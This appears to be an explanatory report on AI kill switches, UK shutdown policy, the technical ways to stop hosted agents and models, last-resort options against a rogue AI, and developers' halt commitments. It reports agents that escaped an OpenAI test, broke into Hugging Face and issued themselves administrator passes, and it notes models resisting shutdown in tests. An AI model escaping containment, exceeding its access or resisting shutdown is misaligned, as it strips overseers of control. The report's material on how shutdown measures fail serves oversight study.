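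Sobel had encouraged the House of Lords to take up his idea, and in early September the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones tabled an amendment for what he called "a necessary emergency kill switch". He said the government lacked a clear statutory power to direct an emergency shutdown. On 11 September a government spokesperson rejected the idea, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026). The spokesperson said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking access to models in the UK would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. The spokesperson added that companies had "a clear responsibility" to develop their products safely.

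The spokesperson was right that Britain cannot stop development abroad. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) points out that no British developer makes general-purpose models, and that the UK depends on American and Chinese ones. Stricter rules might also lead foreign companies to keep their models out of the UK. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU.

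But Clement-Jones wanted a power for emergencies, not a way to end AI development. If a malfunctioning model in a British data centre were attacking the electricity grid, turning it off would help even if copies kept running in California, though it would not help if the attack came from a model in California. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) describes this limit in its headline and adds that British firms need to reduce their reliance on foreign technology.

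### Whether the UK changed its position

The government had been less dismissive a week before the rejection. On 4 September, Howse (2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security. On 8 September, the government declined to back Sobel's bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, but did not rule out narrower measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Officials repeated on 11 September that they were considering "targeted" action.

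In his October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He said that openly distributed models meant Britain could not be "an isolated island". He told developers not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control, but placed no duty on them. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found no new regulatory power or timetable in the announcement, according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

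A week later the government did propose a new power. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment of 19 October that would help officials understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith fears that it gives ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their models and penalise those that refuse. Miller describes a narrower power for the government to gather information after an incident in which someone had lost "oversight or control" of an AI agent. Chi Onwurah, an MP, asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, and he said he might have to write to her.

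Neither account mentions a power to shut anything down. But if Smith is right about the clause's scope, the clause weakens part of the September argument. A foreign developer would come under the law when a British energy company or data centre used its model, so the government must have thought it had some power over companies abroad.

By 30 November the prime minister's tone had changed. Burnham said the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" as AI came closer to improving itself without human direction, and promised to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office statement *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails that he wants countries to adopt. One is that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong "and step in". The statement doesn't specify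 who would step in or how, and it announces no shutdown power. The government therefore still has no plan for a British kill switch, but it now treats the fact that other countries would carry on developing AI as a reason to negotiate with them.

Des Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, thinks such negotiations could succeed because no state has an interest in anyone building an uncontrollable technology that could end its sovereignty. This argument is sound for a system that everyone agrees is uncontrollable. But a government may believe that its own developers will keep control and only its rival's will fail, in which case it would still want to race.

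### The cost of waiting

Even a halt that every country joined would delay the benefits of AI. Reason recalls an 1889 cartoon that attacked electricity after a telegraph worker died in a tangle of live wires, and considers it fortunate that nobody imposed a moratorium. When lawmakers called for a moratorium on superintelligence, a UK minister told them that the best protection from future AI harms was to become a leader in developing and deploying AI, according to MLex's *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*.

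The electricity example does not count against every halt, because New York had workers cut down unsafe overhead wires after that death and electric light still spread. Electrical accidents killed people one at a time, so engineers could learn from each one. People who fear a loss of control over AI think the first serious accident could be too large to learn from. A delay is a small sacrifice if they are right, but if they are wrong, patients will wait longer for medicines that AI could have helped to find.

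### Costs that only large developers can absorb

Large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. If a tested shutdown mechanism and the staff to run it cost $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of that revenue on them. A company with $500 million would spend 4%, and a start-up might not be able to pay. David Sacks made a political version of this argument in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that damaged start-ups.

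The usual reply is to apply targeted rules only to the most powerful models, as Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, proposes in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. The House bill takes roughly this approach by setting a $500 million revenue threshold. This spares start-ups the cost of building a switch, although those that build their products on a large company's model would still lose service if that model were shut down.

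A slowdown agreement could also entrench the leading companies, depending on what it limits. If developers agree to stop at a fixed level of capability, as OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed, the leaders wait at the limit while smaller companies catch up. If they agree to a maximum rate of progress, everyone slows down and the leader stays ahead. Opponents who worry about entrenchment should object more to a limit on speed than to a limit on capability. Either kind could hurt newcomers if the largest companies wrote the rules.

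### False comfort

TechRound argues that a legal kill switch without the technical infrastructure behind it is "a declaration rather than a control". A single switch may not stop a frontier model, which may run as many copies in several data centres, while agents built on it work inside other companies' systems. People also have to notice the problem, believe what they are seeing and decide to act.

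Narayan's speech draws a parallel with Britain's early laws to protect children in factories, which achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. Parliament created an inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan was arguing for stronger institutions, not against kill switches. The Associated Press reported that the US counterpart to the UK's AI Security Institute has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget. An American official deciding whether to shut down a model might have few government experts to ask.

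A switch could also make lawmakers feel they had dealt with the problem. The CyberScoop article recommends compulsory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear liability rules instead. These measures are compatible with a kill switch, and the California panel's plan combines a shutdown power with independent tests. In Britain, rejecting a switch did not quickly lead to stricter rules, judging by Polo's assessment of the government's plans a month later.

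Supporters of a switch often concede its limits. Writing in PoliticsHome, Sobel called the power necessary but "not without its limits", and said it left open what to do about AI more capable than the engineers overseeing it. A speaker in the Canadian Parliament, quoted on openparliament.ca, admitted that "branding is hard" and explained that "off-switch" meant the technical, institutional and legal capability to impose strict limits on AI if politicians ever wanted to, not a plan to shut all of it down. This definition is more accurate than the metaphor, but building that capability would take years of work by inspectors, engineers and diplomats.

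### Which halts the objections count against

Some objections apply to only one of the two measures. Someone who accepts that a government kill switch would invite abuse can still want developers to agree on a pause, and someone who rejects a pause can still want the government to have an emergency shutdown power.

| Objection | What it counts against | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed benefits | Any long halt to development, whoever orders it | Evidence that the danger outweighs the delay |
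| Rivals abroad | Any halt to development that leaves out a capable rival | An agreement that includes the rival |
| Harm to dependent services | Any shutdown of a model in use, by a developer or a government | Milder measures and backup suppliers |
| Political abuse | Mainly a government switch | Narrow triggers and fast court review |
| Unclear authority | A badly drafted law | A named decision-maker, target and trigger |
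| A weak point for attackers | A law that gives outsiders direct control of servers | Leaving the company to carry out orders |
| Entrenchment | Rules that apply to small developers, and limits on pace | Size thresholds, or limits on capability instead |
| False comfort | Relying on a switch alone | Regular tests and expert inspectors |

Better drafting can address many of these objections, but it can only reduce the risk of abuse. A shutdown power is useful in an emergency only if officials can use it before a court has heard the evidence, and a dishonest official could do the same. Whether to accept that risk depends on how likely a runaway system seems compared with a vindictive government. The United States had some experience of both in 2026.

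## What a shutdown mechanism can and cannot stop

Stopping an AI model doesn't always stop the work it has started, and no switch can stop every copy of a model. What a shutdown mechanism can stop depends on where the model runs and who controls the machines involved.

An AI agent has at least two parts, often on different companies' computers. The model runs on chips in a data centre. A separate program, which may run on a customer's machine, sends the model a task and carries out the action in the model's reply, such as sending an email. The program then sends the result to the model, which replies with the next action. People can break this loop at several points.

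The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, published interim advice about AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* quotes its recommendation that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. The agency warned that ending the agent's program may not be enough, and that staff may also have to restrict its network access and cut its connection to the computers that run the model. The UK government rejected a national kill switch three weeks later, but that decision is compatible with the NCSC's advice, which concerns each organisation's ability to stop its own agents.

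### Five ways to stop a hosted model

The table gives typical times, counted from the moment when someone with the authority to act decides to do so.

| Action | Who can take it | How fast it works | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the agent's process (its running program) | Whoever runs the computer it is on | Seconds | Other copies of the agent, and jobs it started elsewhere |
| Revoke its credentials and keys | The account's owner, or the service that issued them | Seconds to hours | The agent itself, and any request a service has already accepted |
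| Cut its network links | Whoever runs the network | Seconds to minutes | Programs on the isolated machine, and jobs outside it |
| Withdraw the model from its servers | The developer and any other company hosting the model | Minutes to hours | Agents that switch to another model, and ordinary software they started |
| Cut the power | The data centre's operator or electricity supplier | At once, unless batteries and generators take over | Copies in other data centres |

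Ending the process is the simplest step, but data centres often use software that restarts a program whenever it stops, so staff have to disable that software too. In tests, some models have acted against shutdown instructions, so the shutdown control should be somewhere the agent cannot reach.

A credential is anything that proves an agent's right to use a service, such as a password or a temporary digital pass. Some services check only a pass's expiry date, so a cancelled pass keeps working until it expires. The NCSC therefore recommends short-lived credentials. An agent with a one-hour pass loses its access within the hour even if nobody has noticed anything wrong. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular also recommends credentials that expire, so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity". The NCSC also recommends a separate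 identity for each agent. If ten agents share a credential, cancelling it to lock out a faulty one locks out the other nine as well.

An agent has network links to the outside world and to the model. Cutting the link to the model leaves the agent's program running but with no new decisions to carry out. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC advises organisations to make this possible by keeping agents separate from the systems that run the model. But the strictest of the agency's four levels of network restriction has no external access and a model hosted on site. This makes it harder for an agent to get out, but an outside supplier can no longer stop the agent by cutting it off from the model, so the organisation has to stop the model itself.

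Withdrawing the model affects every agent that uses it, including those that are working properly. Cutting a data centre's power also affects everything else in the building. It may not stop the model, because models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, as Vox points out. If one centre loses power, another may take over its requests. The weights also remain on the data centre's storage drives after a power cut.

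IT Brew asks who gets to shut off the AI in software a company has bought, the supplier or the company's own head of technology. The supplier can withdraw the model and the customer can revoke the agent's credentials, each without asking the other. Neither can necessarily do the other's part, so they need to agree beforehand who will do what.

### A payment and a job on another company's server

Suppose that at 10:00 a company's AI agent instructs the company's bank to pay £40,000 to a supplier and starts a job on another company's server. The job is an ordinary program that will send customer records to an outside address every hour from 11:00 until midnight. At 10:05 an employee realises that both actions were mistakes.

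| What staff do at 10:05 | The agent's next action | The payment | The job on the other server |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the agent's process | Doesn't happen | Goes ahead | Continues |
| Revoke the agent's credentials | Fails if it needs them | Goes ahead if the bank has accepted it | Continues until it next has to present a revoked credential |
| Cut the company's network links | Doesn't happen if the model runs elsewhere | Goes ahead | Continues |
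| Have the supplier withdraw the model | Doesn't happen unless the agent switches to another model | Goes ahead | Continues, because it doesn't use the model |
| Have the power cut at the model's data centre | Doesn't happen unless another data centre takes over | Goes ahead | Continues |

All five steps can prevent the agent from making more mistakes, but none cancels the payment. Gulf News uses a similar example and advises a business to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop. The bank can cancel a pending payment. If the payment has already gone through, the company has to ask the supplier to return the money.

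The other company has to end the job on its server. If it does so before 11:00, no records leave. If nobody remembers the job until 17:30, seven batches have already gone, although the agent that started it stopped that morning. Staff can find such jobs only if they have a record of what the agent did, so the NCSC recommends logging agents' actions and network traffic, if possible in a form that nobody can alter.

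A company can also limit the damage beforehand. It could let the agent check invoices but not pay them, as Gulf News suggests, or have the bank hold every payment from an agent for an hour. In this example, the hold would have made the five-minute delay harmless.

### A model that only its developer hosts

A shutdown should be easiest when one company owns the model and controls the computers it runs on. OpenAI was in that position in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Most of them used a research model that the company had never released. OpenAI still took 12 days after the agents escaped to begin shutting them down, and another nine to find the last running version of the model.

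OpenAI had two earlier chances to stop the tests. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began, a security tool flagged unusual activity by agents in the same kind of test. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that the staff on call investigated and advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal service and taken control of it, OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It restarted the tests two days later. On 8 July, agents reached the public internet through another flaw in the same kind of software.

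The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face's own staff responded first. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it had closed the flaws, removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. It did this without knowing whose model was responsible. The victim of an attack can therefore stop it on its own systems without access to the model, but cannot stop the agents from attacking someone else.

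On 19 July, 11 days after the agents had reached the internet, OpenAI received the alert that led to the shutdown. The alert concerned their activity inside OpenAI's own network. The company connected the alert to Hugging Face only the next day, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

On 20 July OpenAI used several of the layers at once. Its staff ended six groups of programs that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used to exchange messages. They also blocked the test from running and initially cut off all outbound network access for this type of research. By 23 July the company had shut down all work involving that family of models and locked up the weights. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model and of others derived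 from it. On 29 July it shut down one more saved version, which had been running with little traffic.

Revoking credentials doesn't always lock an agent out. On 19 July, some agents found a digital signing key that others had left behind and used it to issue themselves a new administrator pass. Staff must replace the key as well as cancel the pass, because an agent with the key can make another.

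The controls mostly worked once people decided to use them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The company accepts that, with hindsight, some early signs could have prompted an earlier response. On 27 June, staff could have stopped the test but saw no reason to, so a better switch would not have helped.

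Even a fast response leaves time for damage. Hugging Face's log of the attack contains more than 17,000 events, or about 240 an hour if they were spread evenly over three days. Agents working at that rate could do a great deal in the roughly one hour that OpenAI's newer rules allow for an alert and a decision to pause.

### A model that cloud companies also host

Many customers use a model through a cloud company instead of directly through its developer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as Anthropic's own service. In June 2026, three days after its release, it became the first model a government had forced off general sale, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

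The US government and Anthropic each made part of the decision. The Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports that the Commerce Department's letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, covered only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic then disabled Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5, for everyone.

The government cited national security, but its letter did not explain the concern. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way to "jailbreak" the model, or get around its safeguards. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* traces the order to researchers at Amazon, who had used Fable 5 to get information on carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic said the technique had revealed only a few minor weaknesses, all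 previously known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but by its account officials had offered only verbal evidence, so outsiders had little to judge by.

The concern was what people might do with the model, not that it was out of control, so the case is better evidence of how quickly a company can withdraw a model than of how it would handle a runaway one. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model answered at 9:57 p.m. and returned an error at 9:59, more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic may have spent much of that time deciding how to comply.

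Users got an error message with instructions to switch to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that the order did not cover. An agent set up to switch automatically could have continued its task almost without interruption. Automatic switching is convenient for a business, but in an emergency it could make the shutdown ineffective, because the replacement model would receive the same faulty instructions. Staff would have to stop the agent as well as withdraw the model.

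Anthropic also kept the weights, so the withdrawal was reversible. On 26 June the government let it offer Mythos 5 to selected government organisations again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July with new safeguards that blocked some cybersecurity questions and passed them to Opus 4.8. Cloud customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft regained access soon afterwards.

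Cloud partners make a shutdown harder to complete because every host has to act. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised customers to check whether a provider might keep sending their requests to a suspended model. If three hosts withdraw a model within an hour and a fourth takes a day, agents that use the fourth can keep acting for the rest of that day. But partners can also withdraw the model if the developer can't or won't.

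### Stolen and published weights

A shutdown mechanism fails once someone else has the weights, because that person then controls every layer, deciding when to end the process, who gets credentials and whether the machine has a network connection.

Copying can also be much faster than detection. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a thief could copy in under 15 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. OpenAI took 11 days to receive the alert that led to its July shutdown. Even if the police seized the thief's computers, they couldn't be sure no other copy existed.

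A developer could train a model to stop working when it receives a secret code, but someone with the weights could keep training it until it ignored the code. Stopping the model would then require finding the computers it runs on and shutting them down one site at a time, as a power company or court could do. That is more practical for a frontier model running thousands of agents, which needs a lot of expensive hardware, than for a small model on a laptop.

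Developers also can't switch off copies of a model that others run from published weights, and many people want published weights for that reason. During its investigation in July, Hugging Face found that the safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests because those models couldn't distinguish someone studying an attack from someone carrying one out. It instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. No developer could have switched off that copy, and the data about the attack never left the company.

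The suspension of Fable 5 gave other countries a reason to want such copies. Researchers at the University of Surrey responded with a paper recommending that Britain run frontier AI locally as protection against a "foreign kill switch". If enough customers follow that advice, each use of a switch will reduce the number of systems that the next use can stop.

### Controls built into chips

A control in the chip could stop a stolen model, because the thief still needs hardware to run it. Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI described one version to Hall. Each data-centre chip would need a "keep-alive" message from the authorities every minute, and would stop working if the message didn't arrive. Officials could shut down the chips they suspected by withholding the messages, without having to find the stolen model or send it a command.

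The chip would need a secure way to check that messages were genuine, or a thief could forge them. It would also have to resist tampering by its owner, who could work on it in a laboratory for months. A chip does the same kinds of calculation whichever model it runs, so officials who didn't know which chips the thief was using would have to stop innocent users' chips too. A failure at the office sending the messages could stop every chip within a minute.

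Nitzberg's signal is only a proposal. He told Hall that an AI kill switch is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality". In August 2025 David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, wrote that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them, because they would create a weakness for attackers to exploit. In September 2026 Nvidia launched Sentry, which IT Brew describes as hardware-level protection that aims to monitor agents and quarantine those that leave their boundaries. Sentry could help a company stop its own agents, but a thief would have no reason to turn it on.

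Even if every new chip had a keep-alive control, the chips already in use would not. A thief could run a stolen model on those until they wore out or became too slow to be useful. Governments would therefore have to require chip controls years before they needed them.

### Last-resort options against a rogue AI

If an AI system had spread to computers all over the world, unplugging a few data centres would not stop it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the RAND Corporation, considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice. It assumes that the system threatens a catastrophe so soon that extreme measures might be justified. The incidents of 2026 were nothing like this, and Vermeer told Hall that local measures could have been enough to deal with them.

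The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that creates high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. But a strong pulse would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, so the data centres that matter most might survive.

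Using nuclear explosions to stop an AI might destroy the power grid, and people would need electricity to fight whatever remained of the AI. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer doubts this option would ever be viable, and thinks that if officials knew where the system was running, they would do better to cut the power there.

Another option is to shut down the internet, which would make it harder for the system to spread or to coordinate its copies. Vermeer examines three ways to do it:

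- **Routing.** The largest network companies could stop announcing the routes by which data reaches them. Nearly all of them would have to do so at once, and most are probably outside the United States.
- **The naming system.** Computers use this system to turn website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the servers at its core, and nine have their headquarters on US territory, which makes this the easier option. Most look-ups would fail after about a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
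- **Physical connections.** Workers could disconnect the exchange points where networks meet, and the undersea cables between continents. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some key cables could disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchange points in all, as well as satellites and private links, so some traffic would always get through.

Any of these measures would do enormous harm, because banks, emergency services and industrial control systems depend on the internet. They would also only contain the AI, so people would still have to remove it from every infected computer and organise that work without the internet.

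The last option is to use other AI systems against the rogue one. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue system needed. Another would search for and delete copies of the rogue system. These tools would do less damage than nuclear explosions if they worked, but they are still speculative, and developers could lose control of them too.

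Vermeer concludes that none of the existing options is likely to be reliable, so governments should focus on preventing such a situation and plan together before one arises. Planning could make some options less dangerous. For example, network companies in other countries might agree in advance to disconnect on request, and nuclear powers could arrange a way to tell each other that an explosion was not an attack.

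## How AI developers' promises to halt have fared since 2023

A shutdown mechanism stops a model only if somebody decides to use it, and a halt commitment is meant to settle that decision in advance. The commitment is useful only if the developer keeps it when it has strong reasons not to stop. Developers have made enough written promises since 2023 to give some evidence of whether they would, though much of it concerns promises that are easier to keep than a promise to halt.

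### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. None of the commitments was a promise to halt. The companies said they would make sure that products were safe before release, but they specifically promised to test the models and share information about risks, not to hold back a model that failed.

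*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed it had done what the item required. Two researchers each scored every item independently, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

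The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 items, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%. The results varied at least as much between promises as between companies:

| What the companies promised | Result |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | All 16 did |
| Mark or trace AI-generated audio and images | Average score 92% |
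| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Average score 34%; eight companies scored zero |
| Protect unreleased weights | Average score 17%; 11 companies scored zero |
| Share non-public information with the government | Two did (OpenAI and Anthropic) |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | None did |

The 92% is inflated because half the companies made no audio or image models and received the points automatically. The 17% comes from the paper's abstract. The results section gives 22.9%, but the company scores listed there fit 17%.

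Companies did best on commitments that also served their business. Reporting what a model can do helps advertise it, as Wang and colleagues suggest, whereas guarding model weights costs money and impresses few customers. But secrecy could explain part of the difference, because describing security measures in detail would help attackers. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company that scored zero may have done the work without disclosing it.

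The scoring was generous in other ways. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also cannot be used to tell whether the promises changed companies' behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a closer match to what the first group was already doing.

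Later assessments have mostly measured things other than whether developers kept their promises. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute graded seven developers' safety practices against its own standards, so a company could keep every promise it had made and still get a low grade. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and no company got more than a D for planning against existential risks.

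### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul signatories of May 2024 promised to publish safety frameworks by the February 2025 summit in France, a promise that outsiders can easily check. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 20 signatories, including four that joined after Seoul, and 12 companies with published frameworks.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the companies that had not published a safety policy by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Four of them were among the original 16: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Two others from the original group produced less than they had promised. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other ten kept the promise, though some were late.

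xAI was one of the late ones. It brought a draft to the February deadline, said it would finish within three months, and published the final text in August. It also launched its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a safety report, which followed in August.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took about three weeks to publish a first, short safety report. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had called the March version experimental and said it was honouring its commitments. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model. The Seoul commitments cover only frontier AI, so this may have been consistent with them, but OpenAI itself decided which of its models counted.

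These lapses concern documents, and a company that publishes a report three weeks late might still stop training when it should. But publishing a report is far easier than halting training, and several companies still failed to do it on time.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required Anthropic to move a model up a level and apply stricter safeguards as its dangerous capabilities grew. Anthropic (2023) called the policy "a public commitment to a concrete framework" and said the framework would evolve.

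In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a document welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic described perhaps the most notable part of its own policy as a "commitment to pause the scaling" of models, delay their release, or both, whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for the next level. Anthropic used slightly softer wording when it announced the policy, writing that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". The promise did not depend on what rivals were doing.

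Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) still opens by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. By then, however, Anthropic had loosened several of the rules that determined when this commitment would apply.

Some of these changes followed lapses that the company reported itself. Anthropic's public page about the policy (Anthropic, 2026) lists four from the first year. The company finished one round of tests three days late, changed a test of autonomy without updating the policy, left some basic techniques out of its tests, and failed to design one set of tests to provide the required safety margin. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had posed more than minimal risk, which seems fair. In the new version of the policy, it extended the interval between tests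 from three months to six and replaced the fixed safety margin with a more general requirement.

Anthropic made two changes in 2025, closer to the time when its rules would apply. In 2023 it had promised to write the ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3, but ASL-4 was still largely undefined in February 2026. In March 2025 it dropped a related commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below, arguing that capability thresholds did not come in neat groups. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards. That month it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the main danger at that level was large numbers of people misusing the model, which theft by an employee would hardly affect.

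### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and removed the general promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep the risk low. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

An appendix still contains a duty to delay, but the duty depends on competitors and applies only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could greatly speed up AI research.

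| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
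| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close behind or ahead, and has not shown that its model is safe | Nothing in the appendix requires a delay |

Anthropic's own table omits the last row, which describes the usual state of the race, since its leaders are, by Amodei's account, rarely more than a few months apart. Even in the first row, Anthropic has to wait only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A developer that waits long enough will lose its lead, so waiting tends to end the duty. In the second row, a single competitor can release Anthropic from the duty by being careless, or by being careful without producing strong evidence.

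Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in the post announcing it. The first is that capability thresholds turned out to be vague. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and a more powerful model is available by the time such studies finish.

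The other reasons are political and technical. In 2023 Anthropic hoped that by the time models reached the higher levels, governments would see the danger and help to impose safeguards on everyone. Instead, it writes, policy has shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards it had in mind may also be impossible for one company to put in place alone. The post cites a RAND report that describes the strictest standard of weight security as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to satisfy, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

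All three rest on Anthropic's argument in the policy that if it stopped and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company concedes that this situation had not yet arisen, but it wanted to change the policy beforehand.

Critics thought the timing was the problem. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every developer's safety promises worthless. He asks why any other developer should make such a promise if Anthropic can't. The original promise was supposed to withstand competitive pressure, but the company told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

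On the text alone, Anthropic changed its promise without breaking it. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), summarises the first version of the policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready before the next level. Nothing public shows that Anthropic reached that level without adequate safeguards and carried on, and the policy had always allowed for amendments.

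But the promise may not have been far from applying. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on that risk anyway, so the old policy was not about to force a halt over this model, but it was becoming more demanding with each release.

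Anthropic's argument about rivals is serious, and the game theory of conditional promises supports part of it. A developer that halts regardless of what others do gives them no reason to halt. But it was common knowledge in 2023 that a company pausing alone would fall behind. By 2026, Anthropic no longer expected governments to step in before keeping its promise would put it at that disadvantage.

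### How the trigger moved

Anthropic has kept revising the policy since February, releasing version 3.1 in April and reaching version 3.4 by 8 July. It has added a statement, found in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" even where the appendix does not require it. The six-week training delay that Scripps News reported in November is a pause of this kind, which Anthropic was free not to make.

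The definition of a "highly capable" model, which triggers the duty to delay, also changed twice. In version 3.0 it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic confirmed that it meant progress, which is harder to double because doubling research effort doesn't necessarily double the results.

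A footnote in version 3.4 gives an example of what doubling the rate of progress means. If developers in an ordinary year use three times as much computing power as the year before and their methods become three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. To double that rate, they would have to fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

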